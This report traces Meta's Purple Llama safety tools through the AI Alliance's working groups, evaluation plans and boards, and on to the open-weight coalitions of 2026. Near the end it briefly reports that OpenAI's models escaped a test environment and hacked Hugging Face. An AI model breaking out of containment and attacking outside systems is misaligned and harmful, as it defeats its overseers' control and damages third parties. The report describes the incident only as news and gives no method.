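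In June 2025, Meta invested about $14 billion in Scale AI for a 49% stake, and Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead its AI work. The investment came a year and a half after Purple Llama's launch and is not evidence that Scale AI worked on the project.

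## How Purple Llama was connected to the AI Alliance

Meta named the AI Alliance as a Purple Llama partner two days after co-founding it with IBM. The two companies later led a safety working group in the Alliance. The group publicized the Purple Llama tools and planned to combine Llama Guard with similar work by IBM and MLCommons, but there is little sign that it finished doing so. By 2026, the Alliance was campaigning mainly to build open models and prevent restrictions on them.

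### The launch on 5 December 2023

The AI Alliance started with 57 organizations, including IBM and Meta. Nearly half were universities or research bodies, such as CERN, NASA and Yale, while almost all the Purple Llama partners were companies.

The Alliance's six broad aims covered safety tools and benchmarks, open models, software for AI chips, skills and research, public education, and events. The first was the closest to Purple Llama. It included "a catalog of vetted safety, security and trust tools", which the Alliance would encourage developers to use. Meta's tools were obvious candidates because they were free, but the founders did not name Purple Llama among the planned projects.

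IBM and Meta planned working groups, a governing board and a technical oversight committee for the Alliance. Darío Gil, head of IBM's research lab, told Fortune that the members were still working out the details and might set up a separate non-profit. *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance* (Weiss, 2023) described the Alliance as an apparent attempt to challenge the dominance of OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

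None of those four companies joined the AI Alliance at launch, and neither did NVIDIA or Anthropic. Ausick (2023), in *IBM (IBM), Meta Platforms (META) Are AI's Good Guys*, concluded that the Alliance included none of the acknowledged leaders in AI development. That conclusion was harsh on Meta, whose Llama 2 was one of the most widely used open models.

ITPro's *Meta and IBM launch new AI alliance, but where's Google and Microsoft?* suggests that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may have been absent because they had already joined the Frontier Model Forum that July. The Forum is concerned with the safety of the most advanced models. This would not explain why Amazon and NVIDIA stayed out, as ITPro does not list either as a member.

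Purple Llama crossed this divide, since its partners included Google Cloud, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Amazon's AWS.

### Members in common

Meta named the AI Alliance and 20 other organizations as Purple Llama partners. Nine of those 20 were founding members of the Alliance: AMD, Anyscale, Dell, Hugging Face, IBM, Intel, MLCommons, Oracle and Together AI.

At least two of the eleven joined soon afterwards. Lightning AI (2023) announced its membership on 7 December, the day Meta launched Purple Llama. Databricks had joined by 8 February 2024, according to its *Furthering Our Commitment to Responsible AI Development Through Industry and Government Organizations* (2024). Neither company mentioned Purple Llama in its announcement.

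It is unclear whether any of the other nine joined later. The Alliance grew to more than 140 members by the end of 2024 and more than 200 by 2026, so one of the nine could have joined without much notice.

The overlap is also weaker evidence of cooperation than it looks, because Alliance members choose which areas to take part in and can change that choice later. A company could join to work on chips, education or policy and have nothing to do with the Alliance's safety projects.

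### The safety working group

In February 2024, the AI Alliance set up its first two working groups, one on safety tools and one on policy. The safety group was to publish guidance and a showcase of tools, and to establish a "definitive set" of benchmarking capabilities for testing models. It would also improve tools for detecting sensitive data, judging the quality of models, and finding and fixing cybersecurity threats. The cybersecurity work overlapped with CyberSecEval.

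Joe Spisak of Meta and Dean Wampler of IBM later led the group, according to the AI Alliance's *Trust & Safety Working Group*. The group met for half an hour every two weeks. Spisak's position gave Meta a direct role in the Alliance's safety work, but his role in Purple Llama, if any, is unclear.

The group surveyed Alliance members at the end of 2024 and received 110 responses. Spisak, Greco and colleagues report in *The State of Open Source AI Trust and Safety* that respondents rated safety about 8 out of 10 as a concern for their applications, mostly for legal and regulatory reasons. Two thirds had not come across a use of AI that was too risky to release. Respondents' top request was better safety tests, because they did not trust the existing ones. They had all joined a coalition for open AI, so their views may not represent those of developers in general.

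Spisak and colleagues also published a list of tools that included four from Purple Llama: Llama Guard, Prompt Guard, Code Shield and CyberSecEval 3. The list included several tools from other launch partners as well, such as IBM's Granite Guardian, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails and Google's ShieldGemma. Two of the post's eleven contributors worked at Meta and four worked at IBM's research division.

This is the closest known equivalent of the catalogue the Alliance promised in 2023, but it does not seem to have been vetted. Spisak and colleagues introduced it as "a brief survey of what we've seen in the community" and called the Llama Guard models "high-performance" without giving test results.

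### The plan to combine the tests

The Alliance took up the request for better tests in February 2025, at an international AI summit in Paris. The AI Alliance's *Announcing the Trust and Safety Evaluations Initiative (TSEI)* sets out a plan with four parts:

- a taxonomy, listing everything a developer might want to test
- evaluators, the programs that carry out each test
- a standard set of software for running them
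- leaderboards, showing how well-known open models score

The AI Alliance's slides from that March, *Trust and Safety Evaluations Initiative* (2025), make the link to Purple Llama explicit. They list Llama Guard, Granite Guardian, IBM's Risk Atlas (a catalogue of AI risks) and AILuminate as work to "unify" in the taxonomy. The Alliance also planned to gather the tools that Meta, IBM and MLCommons used for testing, and to write new tools where tests were missing.

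Suppose a hospital with no AI safety experts on staff has adapted an open model to answer patients' questions. Under this plan, the staff would look up health care on a leaderboard to see which tests matter most and how popular models do on them. They would download those tests and run them on their own chatbot before releasing it. Some of the same checks could then run on live conversations, as Llama Guard does.

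Llama Guard already used a version of the MLCommons categories, so fitting in IBM's longer and differently organized list of risks was probably the harder part of building the taxonomy.

It is unclear how much of this the Alliance built. In March 2026, the AI Alliance's *Trust and Safety* listed the evaluation project, the survey, a call for proposals for new tests, a project ranking safety priorities by industry, and a guide for beginners. The Alliance's guide, *Getting Started with AI Trust and Safety*, covers Meta's safety work and the MLCommons hazard categories. The Alliance also hosts SafetyBAT, a tool for checking how closely safety benchmarks agree with one another.

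By June 2026, the evaluation project had a narrower focus. The AI Alliance's *Trust and Safety Evaluation Projects* describes work on "unit benchmarks", which seem to be modelled on unit tests, the small checks programmers write for individual pieces of software. The Alliance still wanted to fill gaps in taxonomies, tools and leaderboards, but it no longer named Llama Guard in its overview.

### Meta's place on the boards

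On 20 June 2025, the AI Alliance (2025) announced that it had become two linked non-profits: a research and education lab that manages open-source and scientific projects, and a trade association that works on policy, standards and advocacy. US tax law treats the lab as a charity and lets the trade association lobby much more freely.

Anthony Annunziata of IBM became co-chair of both boards, alongside "a representative from Meta" whom the Alliance did not name. The executive director of MLCommons joined the lab's board, so three of the organizations involved in Purple Llama had seats there.

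In April 2026, the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page still listed Meta's representative on each board as "To be announced". By August 2026, a redesigned version of the page listed no Meta seat on either board. Annunziata was now chairman of the lab, which the Alliance had started calling its community board.

This does not prove that Meta left. The university ETH Zurich also had an unfilled seat in April that was gone by August, so the Alliance may have removed the empty seats. The August page lists only Annunziata for the trade association, so it may be incomplete. In July 2026, the AI Alliance's *A vibrant, competitive, open AI industry* still showed Meta second, after IBM, in a sample of ten members. Web pages like these can also go months without an update. They do show that the Alliance had not publicly named a Meta co-chair ten months after promising one.

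### Project Tapestry

In spring 2026, the AI Alliance launched Project Tapestry, a plan for organizations around the world to train open models together. Each participant would contribute to a shared model without handing over its data, and could then adapt the model to its own language, laws or industry and keep control of that version. The Alliance hoped this would help countries and companies that lack the money, data or computing power to train an advanced model alone.

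Yann LeCun became the project's scientific adviser and joined the community board after leaving Meta, where he had been chief AI scientist. He was by then chairman of AMI Labs, which he had co-founded, so his appointment did not give Meta a representative.

Tapestry also made the Alliance less dependent on Meta's models. In 2023, the founders cited Llama 2 as one of the popular open models their members had created. Now the Alliance wanted its own model. It objected that the company releasing an open-weight model usually still makes the main decisions about its data, design and testing. That description would fit Llama, though the Alliance did not name it.

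The launch announcement describes a system that was still being planned. The Alliance scheduled a workshop in Paris for 7–8 May to decide on the design and on which models to develop first. The announcement does not mention Purple Llama or explain how the Alliance would test the finished models for safety.

### Safety work and advocacy

The Alliance's supporters see openness and safety as parts of the same job. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued at the launch that open development lets more people work on safety. On this view, a small company that cannot afford to build its own filter benefits when Meta gives one away, and shared tests help customers compare different suppliers' products.

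The Alliance can also be seen as a lobby for companies that benefit from open models. Its policy working group, which began at the same time as its safety group, was meant to represent people who rely on open-source AI in discussions with policymakers. By 2025, the Alliance listed advocacy for favorable regulation as one of its six areas of work.

The trade association became more combative in 2026. It warned of "a major threat that regulation could significantly block open source AI models" and described "the other side" as well organized and well funded. It planned a public campaign and briefings for Congress and the administration. Membership fees pay for this work, and members at the highest tier get a seat on the committee that steers policy.

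These two accounts are compatible. The working group publicized free tools, including some made by its members' competitors. But its members also had a commercial reason to support better safety tools, which strengthen the case against restricting open models. ITPro doubted that voluntary partnerships could do much and argued that laws and competition would matter more. However, it thought Meta's openness put the company in a better position than its rivals to work with universities.

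### The coalitions of July 2026

Two new coalitions took up the same cause in the summer of 2026, as the US government debated how to respond to Chinese open-weight models. The first formed around an open letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July. Its 25 initial signatories included Meta and five of its Purple Llama launch partners: Dell, Hugging Face, IBM, Microsoft and NVIDIA.

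Microsoft's updated copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists more than 270 companies and groups that had signed by 3 August, including 15 of the 20 launch partners. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, the four partners whose absence from the AI Alliance had drawn attention in 2023, had all signed. OpenAI had also signed, but Anthropic had not.

The signatories accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since a developer cannot take back a released model. But they argued that closed models can also fail or leak, and that defenders need AI as capable as the attackers'. They asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to base any protections on demonstrated harm.

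Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that open-weight models become harder to control as they grow more capable, because developers can't revoke or update them after release. Purple Llama's tools help developers who want to run a model safely, but they don't solve that problem, because someone who wants to misuse an open model can leave Llama Guard out.

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that a company's business often predicts its position. Anthropic and OpenAI earn money by selling access to closed models, while NVIDIA sells more chips when there are more models to run. OpenAI's signature is an exception to this pattern.

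NVIDIA launched the second coalition, the Open Secure AI Alliance, on 27 July. It is separate from the AI Alliance, despite the similar name. The coalition's members share open tools for defending software and AI agents against attack, and it has since become a project of the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software.

The launch came after OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026). When Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the work. The company then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to analyze more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, according to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*.

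This is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model they can run themselves. It doesn't settle whether open models help defenders more than attackers. It also doesn't test Amodei's argument about released weights, because the models that broke in were OpenAI's, running inside its own tests.

The table shows which launch partners were members of the AI Alliance, which were signatories of the letter on 3 August, and which were on NVIDIA's list of Open Secure AI Alliance members in October 2026. "Unclear" means the company was not a founding member but may have joined later.

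| Organization | AI Alliance | Open-weight letter | Open Secure AI Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Co-founder | Yes | No |
| AMD | Founding member | Yes | No |
| Anyscale | Founding member | No | Yes |
| Dell | Founding member | Yes | Yes |
| Hugging Face | Founding member | Yes | Yes |
| IBM | Co-founder | Yes | Yes |
| Intel | Founding member | Yes | Yes |
| MLCommons | Founding member | No | No |
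| Oracle | Founding member | No | No |
| Together AI | Founding member | Yes | No |
| Databricks | Joined by February 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Lightning AI | Joined December 2023 | Yes | No |
| AWS (as Amazon) | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Bain | Unclear | No | No |
| Cloudflare | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Dropbox | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Google Cloud (as Google) | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
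| NVIDIA | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Orange | Unclear | No | No |
| Scale AI | Unclear | Yes | No |

Ten of the 20 launch partners were in NVIDIA's coalition by October. NVIDIA calls all the coalition's members "inaugural partners", but some joined after it launched. Amazon joined on 4 August, when the coalition had more than 120 members, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. The AI Alliance is not listed among the coalition's members or the letter's signatories.

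NVIDIA was more specific about its partners' contributions than Meta had been in 2023. It credited Microsoft with software that finds security flaws, Cloudflare with a similar tool and Amazon with a language for limiting what AI agents may do. NVIDIA's own contributions included NeMo Guardrails. Some of these projects already existed, so the listed companies had not necessarily built something new for the coalition. Several members, including Hugging Face, were also helping to draft rules for confidentially sharing reports of AI security incidents.

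Meta was not on NVIDIA's October list. Callahan, in *Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance Has 37 Members*, wrote that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had "declined to join", but their absence alone doesn't show that they turned down an invitation. However, according to SalesTechStar's *Meta Joins Coalition for Secure AI as Premier Sponsor*, Meta is a premier sponsor of the Coalition for Secure AI, which develops security standards, alongside Google, IBM, Microsoft and NVIDIA.
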